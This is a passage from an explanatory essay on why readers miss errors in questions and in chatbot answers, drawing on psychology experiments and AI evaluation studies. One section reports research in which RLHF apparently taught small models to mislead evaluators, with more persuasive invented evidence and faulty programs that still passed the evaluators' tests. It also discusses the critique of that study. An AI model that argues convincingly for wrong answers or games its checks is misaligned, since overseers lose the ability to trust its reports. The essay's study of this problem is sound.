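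The answer depends on what the reader is doing. If missing an error is ten times as bad as questioning a correct detail, as it might be in instructions for taking a medicine, the best value of c in the same example falls from 2.2 to about −0.1. At that value, the reader would catch 73% of the errors but also question 35% of the correct details. Reading such instructions as trustingly as trivia is a mistake, even if the same habit serves the reader well elsewhere. These experiments can't show how well people adjust to such stakes, because a wrong answer cost participants at most part of a small bonus.

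## Are readers being cooperative, or not trying hard enough?

Someone who answers "two" to the Ark question may have noticed the wrong name but answered anyway, because the question is clear enough and insisting on Noah would seem pedantic. If most people do this, the Moses illusion is largely a result of politeness. Another explanation is that people could catch the error but don't make the effort. Errors due to politeness should disappear when people have explicit permission to object, and errors due to lack of effort should become less common when people are rewarded for reading carefully.

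### What a cooperative listener assumes

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of cooperation in conversation in 1975. As *Is the Pope Catholic?* (2023) summarises it, he saw conversation as a rational activity in which people pursue a common goal, and he identified four maxims that they normally follow:

- Quality: say only what you have good reason to believe.
- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
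- Relevance: keep to what matters for the conversation.
- Manner: be clear and reasonably brief.

Listeners rely on these maxims to work out what speakers mean. If someone offers a friend a drink and the friend replies "Is the Pope Catholic?", the reply is irrelevant when taken literally. The listener assumes it must be relevant somehow and understands it as an obvious yes. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way a conversational implicature.

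This habit could lead people to answer the Ark question for two reasons. A polite reader notices the wrong name, works out that the questioner meant Noah and answers the intended question. A trusting reader assumes that the questioner has the facts right, as the maxim of Quality requires, and misses the error because they never check the name.

Reder and Kusbit's participants found it easier to overlook distortions than to report them, which is evidence against the idea that readers notice errors but politely ignore them. Speckmann and Unkelbach think this evidence is less decisive than it looks. The comparison assumes that participants remembered and followed their instructions, and overlooking small faults may be easier simply because people normally do this when answering questions. Speckmann and Unkelbach therefore gave their own participants a ready-made way to object to every question.

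### Permission to object

Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with just over 900 participants in total. Each question came with four options, which for the Ark question were "two", "three", "can't say" and "don't know". The researchers told participants that some questions had no answer and that "can't say" was the correct choice for those. Participants could therefore reject a question without having to find a tactful way to correct the experimenter.

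In the first experiment, students gave the illusory answer to 9.74 of the 20 distorted questions, or 49%. Reder and Kusbit had found rates of 32% to 35% when people had to report distortions, so the extra option didn't remove the illusion. But the questions and participants differed, so the higher rate doesn't show that multiple choice makes the illusion worse.

In the first experiment, the options always appeared in the same order and the first one was correct for every sound question, so participants could have learned to pick it without much thought. For the second experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach recruited 200 participants online in the United States and shuffled the options for half of them. They also replaced "can't say" with the clearer "This question can't be answered in this form".

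Neither change affected the illusion much. Participants gave 10.89 illusory answers out of 20 when the order was fixed and 10.15 when it was shuffled, a difference that could be chance. They chose "can't be answered" for about 6.5 of the 20 distorted questions and 0.5 of the 20 undistorted ones. (The article's text swaps these two averages, but its table is correct.) The illusion was almost as common when participants knew the key fact.

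### Does money make people more careful?

The other two experiments, with 315 and 298 students, tested whether readers miss errors because they make too little effort. Everyone received €4 for taking part. One group earned nothing more, while the others won 15 or 30 cents for each correct response and lost the same amount for each wrong one. Answering "don't know" cost nothing. Over 40 questions, the largest possible bonus was €6 or €12.

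In the third experiment, illusory answers fell from 9.58 out of 20 without a bonus to 8.05 with the higher one. The trend was statistically reliable, but only in the full sample. A planned check after 150 participants had found no effect. The fourth experiment used the clearer wording of "can't be answered", and its drop from 8.24 to 7.49 was not reliable. Speckmann and Unkelbach then pooled the two experiments, with these average responses to the 20 distorted questions:

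| Response | No bonus | 15 cents | 30 cents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Illusory answer | 8.92 | 8.24 | 7.78 |
| "Can't be answered" or "can't say" (correct) | 8.75 | 8.96 | 9.13 |
| "Don't know" | 1.75 | 2.28 | 2.37 |
| Other wrong answer | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The higher bonus removed about one illusory answer in 20, and the trend in the pooled data was reliable. But more than half of the drop came from people answering "don't know" instead, which they also did more often for questions without errors. Correct detections rose by only 0.38 questions, with a margin of error of about one question either way, so there is no good evidence that money helped people catch errors.

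The groups with no bonus and the higher bonus also flagged almost the same number of sound questions, about 2.2 out of 20. These averages give a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 1.06 without a bonus and 1.12 with the higher one, and a response bias (c) of 0.69 and 0.67. People offered the higher bonus seem to have skipped a few more questions but been just as reluctant to call one faulty.

Students on the higher bonus had plenty to gain from doing better. Going by the averages, they earned about €3.90 of a possible €6 on the sound questions, but only about 20 cents of a possible €6 on the distorted ones, because their wrong answers cancelled out nearly all their correct ones.

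The fourth experiment also helps explain why the online participants raised so few false alarms. Its students saw the clearer wording too, but they flagged about one sound question in nine, as students had when the wording was "can't say". The low online rate was therefore probably due more to the people or the questions than to the wording.

Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that people are mostly unable, rather than unwilling, to avoid the illusion. That seems broadly right, but a bonus only makes people try harder if they think more effort would help. A student who feels sure that the answer is "two" has no reason to reread the question for 30 cents. The students had also come to a laboratory and were already earning €4, so they may have been trying fairly hard without a bonus.

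Effort does matter, because people miss more errors when they can't give a question their full attention. In the first experiment by Beucler and colleagues, participants caught 20.4% of the distorted questions in their hurried, distracted first answers and 35.9% when they could reconsider. Another group answered each question only once, with no time limit or memory task, and their accuracy over all the questions was almost the same as in those second answers (64% and 65%). So people who are hurried and distracted miss some errors that they would catch in normal conditions. Still, participants got 63% of the distorted questions wrong both times, so lack of time doesn't explain most of the illusion.

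### What an extra answer option can't rule out

The case against the politeness explanation is now strong. The payment experiments strengthen it more than Speckmann and Unkelbach point out. A student on the higher bonus who noticed the error but politely answered "two" would have ended up 60 cents worse off than by reporting it, and few people would give up that money to be polite to a computer program.

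They go further, though, and reject cooperation as an explanation altogether. They argue that a list containing the correct response already makes the exchange cooperative, so the illusion should disappear if it came from people's expectation of cooperation. This counts against the idea that readers notice the error and suppress an objection, but not against the idea that they trust the questioner enough not to look for an error, because such readers would see no need for the correct response.

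As an invented example, suppose a name gives the reader a slight feeling that something is wrong, and that this feeling is five times as common with false names as with correct ones. If the reader thinks the questioner gets one name in 100 wrong, the probability that this name is false is about 5%, and the reader can reasonably ignore the feeling and answer. If the reader thinks half the names are false, the same feeling raises the probability to about 83%, and the reader should object. Readers who see a button marked "can't be answered" can infer that some questions are faulty, but not how many.

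The list of options may even encourage trust, because a questioner who prints "two" next to the Ark question seems to confirm that the question has an answer and that "two" is a sensible candidate. Speckmann and Unkelbach note that people also tend to avoid "none of the above" in multiple-choice tests. They doubt that this could explain an illusion as large as the one they found, and high rates of the illusion in experiments without multiple choice support their view.

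In their introduction, they suggest that a partial match might be good enough in a cooperative setting, while a competitive one would lead people to consider every word. Trust would then be part of the partial-matching explanation, because it would determine how loose a match the reader accepts. Their experiments couldn't test this because the questioner was equally trustworthy in every condition. The obvious test is to keep the questions the same and give people a reason to distrust their source.

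### Suspicion in a fishy-smelling booth

In *Something smells fishy*, Lee, Kim and Schwarz (2015) tried to make people distrustful without saying anything about the questions. English speakers call a doubtful offer "fishy", so the researchers tested whether a smell of fish would make people more suspicious. They attached a piece of paper sprayed with fish oil or water under the table in a booth, where students filled in a questionnaire that included the Ark question. *The Smell of Suspicion* (Schwarz and Lee, 2019) reports that 83.3% of the students in the neutral booth missed the error, compared with 58.1% in the booth that smelled of fish.

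The effect is large but rests on very few people. USC Today's *A Fishy Stink Heightens Critical Thinking* gives the group sizes as 31 students in the fishy booth and 30 in the other. The published percentages work out to 13 students noticing the error in the fishy booth and five in the neutral one. CBS News reports 15 instead of 13, which doesn't fit the published percentage. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 22 points. If one more student in the fishy booth had missed the error, the difference would not have been significant at the 5% level in a simple chi-square test.

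Schwarz and Lee argue that the smell made students think more critically rather than reject everything, because it didn't affect their answers to a question with no error in it, which asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. One easy question isn't enough to measure false alarms, so the smell may only have made students more willing to object.

There seems to be no published replication of the Ark result. Schwarz and Lee list several successful repetitions of other fishy-smell experiments, including one in Australia in which people tested their own guesses more critically. The closest to the Ark question is an Israeli study by Sheaffer, Gal and Pansky (2017), which asked people misleading questions about a scene they had watched. Those who answered in a fishy-smelling room were less likely to falsely remember, 48 hours later, objects that only the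 questions had mentioned. This fits the idea that suspicion makes people check more closely, although they were checking against a recent memory of a scene rather than general knowledge.

There are also doubts about the earlier work on smell and suspicion. Replication Index's *Social psychology textbook audit* (2019) examined seven results from a 2012 paper by Lee and Schwarz. All seven were statistically significant and much closer together than chance should allow. The blog concludes that the researchers probably didn't report everything they had tried. The audit doesn't cover the 2015 experiment, but that experiment relies on the same link between fish and distrust and has a similarly borderline result. The 2015 experiment suggests that suspicion might help, but the evidence is too weak to show by how much.

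### Trust by default or constant light checking?

Two broader theories describe how people decide whether to believe what others tell them. Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed in his work on lying, holds that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, an inconsistent story or a warning from a third person.

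Sperber and colleagues (2010) put more weight on checking. They used the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental processes that protect people from being misinformed by others. These include checks on the source, such as whether the speaker is competent and means well, and on the content, such as whether a claim fits what the listener already believes. On this view, people can trust others widely because they stay alert to signs that they shouldn't.

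In the Moses illusion, readers who know about Noah don't seem to use that knowledge, which fits truth by default. But they readily object to Nixon, so they must be comparing the question with what they know to some extent. This partial matching could be a loose form of the content check that Sperber and colleagues have in mind, though Levine could reply that a name as odd as Nixon is itself a trigger. It is therefore hard to choose between the theories from the number of errors people report.

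Beucler and colleagues found that people were less confident when they gave illusory answers. This may be more revealing, since it suggests some checking even when people didn't object. However, the instructions had warned participants that some questions couldn't be answered, so they weren't reading with ordinary trust. Finding the same drop in confidence among people with no reason to expect a faulty question would be more informative.

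An honest mistake also gives a reader fewer reasons for suspicion than a lie does. The speaker has nothing to gain from it and no reason to seem nervous, so a reader who looks for a motive or nervousness will miss it. The reader is left to judge by how competent the speaker seems and how well the claim fits.

### Do people give chatbots the benefit of the doubt?

Grice's maxims suggest why a precise false detail from a chatbot might be convincing. If a friend says that a treaty was signed on 14 March, the listener assumes that the friend has evidence for the exact day and would otherwise have said "in the spring". A language model can produce an exact date whether or not anything supports it, so a reader who makes the same assumption will trust the date too much. This follows from the theory, but nobody seems to have measured how much it contributes to missed errors in chatbot answers.

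*Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (Panfili, Duman and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on how people apply the maxims to machines. In 2019, the researchers had 23 regular users of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, rate its responses from 1 to 5 at a company laboratory. The researchers then decided which responses might have broken a maxim. They counted more than 400 problems of Relevance but only seven of Quality, and participants had rated those seven 4.71 on average.

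The number of Quality problems depends on how many false answers Alexa gave and the researchers noticed, not on what users believed. Their rarity therefore isn't evidence that users trusted Alexa, although Panfili and colleagues interpret it that way. The ratings are better evidence, but only seven responses had Quality problems, and participants also gave high ratings to many responses with other faults.

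One participant asked Alexa for the weather in Mordor, not knowing that it is a fictional place in *The Lord of the Rings*. Alexa misheard and gave the weather for Vidor, Texas. The participant wondered aloud whether Mordor was in Texas, decided that Alexa was right and rated the answer 5. This was a charitable reading of an odd answer, but it reflects ignorance and isn't a semantic illusion.

In the other case, someone asked for the highest point in the Seattle area and heard that the highest point in Seattle is Mount Rainier, which is about three hours away by car. This answer also received a 5. A local resident would almost certainly know that the mountain isn't in the city, so this case is closer to a Moses illusion. But the participant had asked about the area and may have taken "Seattle" to mean the wider region. We can't tell from a high rating whether someone overlooked the mistake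 or noticed it and thought the answer was close enough.

Participants didn't judge Alexa exactly as they would a person. One gave it the top rating after it read out the opening paragraph of Wikipedia's article on astronomy. Another didn't complain when it gave the distance from Seattle to restaurants in Paris, down to a tenth of a mile. Panfili and colleagues suggest that some users saw Alexa as a window onto the internet. If so, they may have trusted the information because of where they thought it came from, without thinking of Alexa as a cooperative speaker. These were short spoken answers from a 2019 assistant, and people may react differently to several paragraphs from a current chatbot.

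*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) is mostly about how well language models understand people. Its participants preferred replies that took account of what a user implied as well as what the user said. A chatbot that responds to what users imply may well seem more competent and so be trusted more, but this preference doesn't show that people miss more errors in its replies.

*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) is also less relevant than its title suggests. Loth and colleagues showed 154 people short pieces of news, some written by humans and some by language models. Participants used one slider to rate whether a human or a machine had written each piece, and another to rate whether it seemed legitimate or fake. On average, neither rating differed reliably between the human and machine texts. GPT-4's texts seemed the most human, scoring 0.20 on a scale from 0 (definitely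 human) to 1 (definitely machine). The later GPT-4o scored 0.47.

Participants in this study did not have to find false details, although its subtitle refers to people's susceptibility to "hallucinations". Recognising who wrote a text is a separate task from recognising an error in it. A reader may correctly guess that a machine wrote an article about penicillin and still not notice that it credits Pasteur with the discovery. The rating of whether a piece seems fake is closer to error detection, but it applies to the whole piece, so it can't show whether a reader noticed one wrong name in an otherwise true text. Loth and colleagues mention truth-default theory only briefly and did not vary how much readers trusted the source.

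It is also unclear whether readers are more charitable toward a chatbot's reply than toward a document. The reply answers the user's own question, so the user may assume that it is relevant, look for the part they asked about and accept the rest as background. But they can also ask the chatbot "Are you sure it was Pasteur?", which they can't do with an encyclopedia page. No published experiment seems to have presented the same text, with the same planted errors, in both forms and counted how many errors readers caught and how many correct details they questioned.

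## What makes errors in generated text hard to notice?

Even a reader who distrusts chatbots will miss an error if nothing in the text draws attention to it. The way language models work suggests three reasons this might happen often: a model's wrong details should usually be close in meaning to the correct ones, its style should stay the same where it is wrong, and its text should contain few of the typos and hesitations that make people doubt a human writer.

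Each prediction has one part about the text and another about its readers. Researchers can test the first part by examining what models write. To test the second, they have to count the errors people catch when they read the text.

### Are a model's errors close impostors?

A language model gives each possible next word a probability based on the text so far, and then picks one of the likelier words. Suppose a model has written "The scientist who discovered penicillin was" and gives Fleming a probability of 90%, Florey 5%, Pasteur 4% and all other names together 1%. (These numbers are invented.) If it picks names at these rates, it will be wrong one time in ten. The probability that a particular wrong name appears, given that the model makes an error, is:

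P(name | error) = P(name) / (1 − P(correct name))

Florey and Pasteur are both close impostors for Fleming. Together they would make up 0.09 / 0.10, or 90%, of the errors, and Nixon would almost never appear.

Real chatbots are more complicated, because developers train them further after they have learned to predict text, and many search the web before answering. To test the prediction, researchers could collect errors that models make in normal use, have people rate how similar each error is to the correct detail, and check whether readers miss more of the similar ones.

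Some examples fit the prediction. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots the same questions. When they asked about refunds for a delayed bus, Le Chat answered with the rules for flights. When they asked about changes to Portugal's National Health Service, DeepSeek included options from Spain and Australia. Both errors fit the general subject of the question, just as Moses fits a question about the Ark. But the researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

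Other errors add false information without replacing a correct detail. Oliveira and colleagues also asked about an invented "AI & Democracy Summit", supposedly held in Brussels in April 2025. Gemini described the event and listed its outcomes, with credible references to related topics. Believing this isn't a semantic illusion, because the reader knows nothing that contradicts it. Partial matching might still explain why the event sounds real, since "Brussels", "AI" and "democracy" fit together well.

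### How often do current models get details wrong?

Error rates vary so much with the task, and with what researchers count, that no single figure describes current models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invent the names of software packages, the ready-made code that programmers install. Each model wrote about 40,000 responses, and between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names they mentioned did not exist. The best model in a comparable study of 2024 models had a rate of 3.59%, so this kind of error has hardly become rarer.

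The models rank differently when the rate of invented names is measured per response instead of per name. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per name but the lowest per response, 2.15%, largely because it refused 31.51% of the requests. If none of the refusals contained an invented name, about 3.1% of its other responses did.

Hallucination rates are much higher on harder tasks. *HalluHard* (2026) contains 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. Rates are probably lower for everyday questions to a current chatbot, because the benchmark's conversations are deliberately difficult and developers have since released stronger models.

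Even the newest models have limited factual recall. On AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the most accurate model as of September 2026 was Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 67% of the questions correctly (Artificial Analysis, *All evaluations*). It declined to answer some of the remaining questions and got others wrong.

The same test has a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 28%. By September 2026 the lowest was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A small model is unlikely to know more than the leading ones, so it presumably declines nearly every question it can't answer. A hypothetical model with an accuracy of 67% and a hallucination rate of 28% would answer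 about 9% of all questions wrongly and decline most of the remaining 24%.

None of these tests measures how many errors people notice. Some errors trigger an error message, though a wrong date in a history answer does not. A programmer who tries to install a package that a model made up will normally get an error message, however convincing the name was, but the installation will succeed if someone has published harmful code under that name.

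### Does the style change where the model is wrong?

People who are unsure of a fact often write about it more vaguely or add "I think". A model produces correct and incorrect sentences by the same process, so there is no obvious reason for its style to change when it gets a detail wrong. The best test would be to collect many correct and incorrect answers from one model, count the hedging words in each, and have people rate the style without knowing which answers are wrong.

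The prediction applies only to the errors a model makes when it answers. Models sometimes decline instead, as GPT-5.4-mini did with nearly a third of the requests for code. If models learn to decline when they are unsure, most of the remaining errors will come with no sign of doubt.

Eye-tracking studies provide some evidence on whether generated text is easy to read in general. *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable with human writing* (Brown, 2025) describes a Danish experiment in which 12 or 13 adults (accounts differ) read passages by Hans Christian Andersen, Karen Blixen and Søren Kierkegaard, and imitations by Microsoft's Copilot, while a camera tracked their eyes. Their eyes paused for less time on the words of the imitations, which usually means a text takes less effort to read.

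However, the readers' pupils were larger for the imitations of Andersen and Blixen, which usually indicates more effort. The imitations also had shorter sentences and fewer long words, so the results may reflect simpler prose more than who wrote it. With so few readers and only three authors, the experiment can't support a general claim about generated text. It also didn't test whether people noticed false details, which would be hard to define in a fairy tale.

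In a larger study, *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 38 students read pairs of short answers from older models, such as GPT-3.5, and choose the better one. The students paused longer on less predictable words, but the correlation was only 0.072, so predictability accounted for about half a percent of the variation in pause length. Readers may therefore spend slightly less time on a false name if it is also a likely one. That probably matters little for missed errors, since Reder and Kusbit's participants spent no less time on the wrong names they missed.

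### Would a few typos help?

Readers who find typos in a report may wonder what else the writer got wrong. Generated text rarely contains typos to raise this suspicion, so readers would presumably catch more false details if it had a few.

In three studies, Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, tested whether people notice an error like the one in the Ark question when there is also an unrelated error, such as a typo or a missing word. The unrelated error seemed to distract people from the error in meaning. Hsu and Kaiser found no clear evidence that noticing a typo makes people process the rest more deeply, and suggest that shallow processing may be the default.

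This is the opposite of what the prediction requires. One possible reason is that participants who are looking for a fault stop after finding one. Another is that the typo makes people more forgiving, as in Gibson and colleagues' experiments, where people corrected odd sentences more often when the surrounding text contained more errors. A reader who has just corrected "anmials" to "animals" may also correct "Moses" to "Noah".

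Typos might affect readers differently in a longer text. A typo on the previous page could lower the reader's opinion of the writer without competing with a wrong name for attention, as a typo next to the name does. Researchers could test this by giving people the same long answer with and without typos, then counting the false details they catch and the true ones they question. For now, there is little reason to think that clean spelling hides errors in generated text.

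### Can readers tell polished falsehoods from polished facts?

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prepared a true and a false summary on each of three topics: silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. The false summaries matched the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style but included inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China and a molecule called "Theanine-B". Each of the 81 online participants read three summaries, one per topic. One appeared on its own, one had an AI label and one had a panel showing how many of its claims had support. Participants rated how factual each summary was, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

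These are the average ratings without the label, with the topics that each average covers:

| | False summaries | True summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| No aid | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum computing) |
| Panel | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum computing) |

Without an aid, participants rated the false summaries no lower than the true ones (p = .43). Zhang and colleagues call this the "Fluency Trap", in which people judge a text by how well it reads. One participant wrote that the texts "sound believable and well written", and another judged them by how they "flowed".

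The difference in topics makes the comparison much weaker than it looks. The only true summary that anyone read without an aid was about quantum computing, while the false ones were about silk and tea, and people may find claims about quantum computing harder to believe. If the three groups of participants were the same size, the average for true summaries also rests on only 27 ratings. The published effect size implies a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way on the difference. So even if the topics made no difference, people could tend to rate true text anywhere from 1.6 points lower to 0.6 points higher than false text.

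All the summaries were equally polished, so the experiment can't show whether polish made people believe them. Testing that would require a clumsily written version of each summary. Zhang and colleagues also excluded people with expert knowledge of the topics and did not check what the others knew, so participants may have believed in the Hua Dynasty because they knew too little to doubt it.

### What the panel adds

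The panel, which showed how many of a summary's claims sources supported (five out of five, for example), had a large effect. With it, participants rated true summaries 4.15 points higher than false ones. However, Zhang and colleagues set the panel by hand, and it was always right. So the result shows that people believe such a panel, and they would probably believe a wrong one too. The researchers accept that their result is an upper limit on how well the panel would work in practice.

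Their automatic version is far from that limit. It splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one and gives every source it finds a weight:

weight = reputation × (share of the claim's names that appear in the search result)³

A government site or Wikipedia has a reputation of 1, and a site such as Reddit has 0.1. Cubing the share of names that a source mentions penalises weak matches, so a Wikipedia page that mentions half of them gets a weight of only 0.125. The program adds up the weights and reduces the total if the model contradicts itself when it answers the same question five times.

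The formula checks whether a source mentions the names in a claim, but not whether it supports the claim. If the claim is that Louis Pasteur discovered penicillin in 1928, a Wikipedia result that mentions Pasteur gets the full weight of 1, even if it is about rabies. This is a form of partial matching, and the program could accept Pasteur for much the same reason that a reader does.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 200 answers from a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. Another model classified 41 of them as hallucinations. The score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen hallucinated one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The part of the score that looks for contradictions does better alone, at 60%, but it can't detect an error that GPT-4o mini repeats every time.

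### Length and references can also reassure readers

Oliveira and colleagues concluded that people recognise fewer errors as answers become more fluent and plausible. Three members of the research team rated four chatbots' answers to 23 questions over three rounds, and two analysts from the same team then reviewed the ratings.

The study's conclusion is a reasonable impression from people who read the answers closely, but the study didn't measure fluency or report what share of the errors the evaluators caught. The rating forms changed between rounds, and so did the questions, which were about public events in the first round, everyday problems in the second and things that don't exist in the third. If evaluators missed more errors in one round, harder questions or tiredness could be the reason.

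The study's evaluators tended to give higher ratings to longer answers and to answers with more references, often without checking whether the references were relevant. In one case, Gemini correctly stated that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field as if they answered the question, and none of the evaluators objected. In another, Le Chat recommended cherry blossom festivals for a trip to Japan in mid-May and mentioned only at the end that the blossom would usually be over. The evaluators rarely reported irrelevant material like this, although the answer itself contained the reason to reject it.

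Oliveira and colleagues cite a study by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in which longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when they were less accurate. A short answer can be fluent, and a long one has more room for errors, so future experiments should vary length and fluency separately.

### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Only errors that people notice lower the score, so this training could, in principle, remove the obvious errors and leave the convincing ones.

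Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them whether each one came from before or after the training. Here is how often they approved wrong work:

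| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more willing to approve everything. The published averages allow a rough check of this for the first row. Approvals of all answers rose by 9.4 percentage points and mistaken judgements by 7.4. If half the answers were right both before and after the training, which is close to the truth, evaluators approved wrong answers about 17 points more often and right ones only about 2 points more often. The table shows a larger rise because it covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

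Before the training, some of the arguments for wrong answers were noticeably flawed. One began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After the training, the arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found their invented evidence more convincing. This is some evidence against the prediction that a model's style stays the same when the model is wrong, at least for small models before RLHF.

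After the training, incorrect programs were harder to read, but they passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and still approved more of them. People can therefore miss more errors in a less fluent text if it passes the check they use.

Evaluators had three minutes, and the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. At an ordinary reading speed, they could read perhaps a fifth of a story, so they often had to rely on the model's argument. The errors they missed therefore weren't semantic illusions. The evaluators were more like someone who asks a chatbot about a long document they haven't had time to read.

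Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. During training, the program had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

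Chandna and colleagues repeated the first of the three experiments with complete stories instead of cut ones, a newer model and some smaller changes. This time, training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. The cuts don't fully explain the original result. When they used the cut stories again with the newer model, it learned little, but its score no longer rose while its accuracy fell, as had happened with the original model. They did not repeat the other two experiments or the part with human evaluators.

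Faults in the code for Wen and colleagues' study affected how the model learned to write its arguments, so the study is weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues still agree that rewarding human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The finding about the evaluators is more secure, because they approved more wrong answers when the arguments were more persuasive, however the model had learned to write them.

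### Unnoticed errors don't lower trust

People base their trust in a source partly on how often they find it wrong. An error they miss doesn't lower their trust unless they discover it later, for example when a colleague corrects them. The error rate a reader sees is the real rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch.

In a hypothetical example, a reader checks 1,000 details from one model and later 1,000 from an improved version. The improved version makes fewer errors, and the reader catches a smaller share of them because they are rarer.

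| | First model | Improved model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong details | 30 | 10 |
| Share caught | 40% | 25% |
| Errors caught | 12 | 2.5 |
| Errors missed | 18 | 7.5 |
| Real error rate | 3% | 1% |
| Error rate the reader sees | 1.2% | 0.25% |

The improved model is better for the reader, who now misses 7.5 errors instead of 18. But the reader also underestimates its error rate by a factor of four, up from 2.5 with the first model. A reader who decides how carefully to check based on the errors they have noticed will cut back on checking more than the improvement justifies.

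If errors occur independently, a reader of even 100 details from the first model has a 70% chance of catching at least one error. With the improved model, the chance is 22%, although 63% of 100-detail passages contain at least one. Most readers of the improved model's text would therefore see no sign that it makes mistakes.

The share of errors caught could also fall even if people read just as carefully. Suppose half of the first model's 30 errors are obvious and half are subtle, and the reader catches 70% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. That gives the 12 caught errors in the table. If developers then remove most of the obvious errors and half of the subtle ones, leaving an average of 2.5 obvious and 7.5 subtle errors, the same reader will catch 25% of them. Training that rewards answers for looking right could have this effect.

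If the reader also wrongly doubts 1% of the correct details and never checks them, the first model will seem to be wrong 2.2% of the time and the improved one 1.2%, so the reader will slightly overestimate the improved model's errors. If the reader checks the details and finds they were right, these false alarms may increase the reader's trust instead.

This is a calculation, and nobody appears to have measured whether people's trust in a chatbot follows it. The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators more often expressed complete confidence in wrong answers about the stories after the model's training. Their confidence was in individual answers, so it doesn't show whether they would trust the model more next time.

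An experiment could test whether learning of an error makes people check a chatbot's next answer more carefully. It would plant errors in the chatbot's answers, record who catches them, and tell a randomly chosen half of the people who missed an error about it. Any difference in how the two halves treated the next answer would then be due to learning of the mistake. Comparing people who caught an error with people who missed it would be misleading, because those who caught it may have been less trusting from the start.

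## Do experts catch the errors that others miss?

Most participants in the experiments so far had only general knowledge of the facts they were reading about. Cantor and Marsh instead tested graduate students in biology and history, who often come across the basic facts of their own field. The students answered questions from both fields while watching for errors. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil. The forty-niners, who rushed to California in 1849, were looking for gold.

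The students fell for fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later. In The Conversation, Fazio gives the example of asking how many atoms of oxygen water contains in addition to its two atoms of helium. Biology students were less likely than history students to answer questions like this, and the pattern reversed for history questions. General suspicion or reading skill would not explain the reversal, because a group with more of either would have done better in both fields.

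But experts still missed errors, even when Cantor and Marsh printed them in bold and underlined them. People are unlikely to skip an underlined word, and any biologist knows that water contains hydrogen, so neither skimming nor ignorance is a good explanation for these misses. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes use a shortcut to judge whether something is true, instead of retrieving the fact.

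### Why could expertise help or hurt?

Expertise could change both numbers in the partial-matching formula, match = (1 − *w*) + *w* × *s*: the wrong word's share of activation (*w*) and the proportion of that share that reaches the right story (*s*). (All the values here are invented, as before.)

Someone with a vague idea of the gold rush thinks of gold and oil as valuable things that people dig for in the American West. If *s* is 0.75 and *w* is one-sixth, the match is 0.96, and a reader who accepts anything above 0.90 will miss the error. A historian's idea of the gold rush includes pans, nuggets and riverbeds, which have little to do with oil. If this reduces *s* to 0.30, the match falls to 0.88, below the threshold, and the historian notices the error.

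But the historian also gets more from the rest of the question. "Forty-niners" may mean little to a general reader, but a historian immediately thinks of California in 1849. If the other words are so informative that the share for "oil" drops to one-tenth, the match rises again to 0.93 and the historian misses the error. Experts may also read familiar material faster and have firmer expectations about its content, which would give them less reason to stop at any one word.

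Cantor and Marsh's results suggest that experts' sharper concepts usually help them catch errors in facts they know very well. Knowing a lot in general may not have the same benefit, since the older adults in Umanath, Dolan and Marsh's study knew more of the answers than the young adults but still missed more errors.

### Physicians who review drafted replies

Answering trivia questions is not much like professional work. Handling patients' online portal messages with help from generative AI is becoming part of physicians' jobs, and Biro and colleagues (2025) tested physicians on this task in *npj Digital Medicine*. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help clinicians with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

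Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. They could edit the draft before "sending" it in the simulation. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
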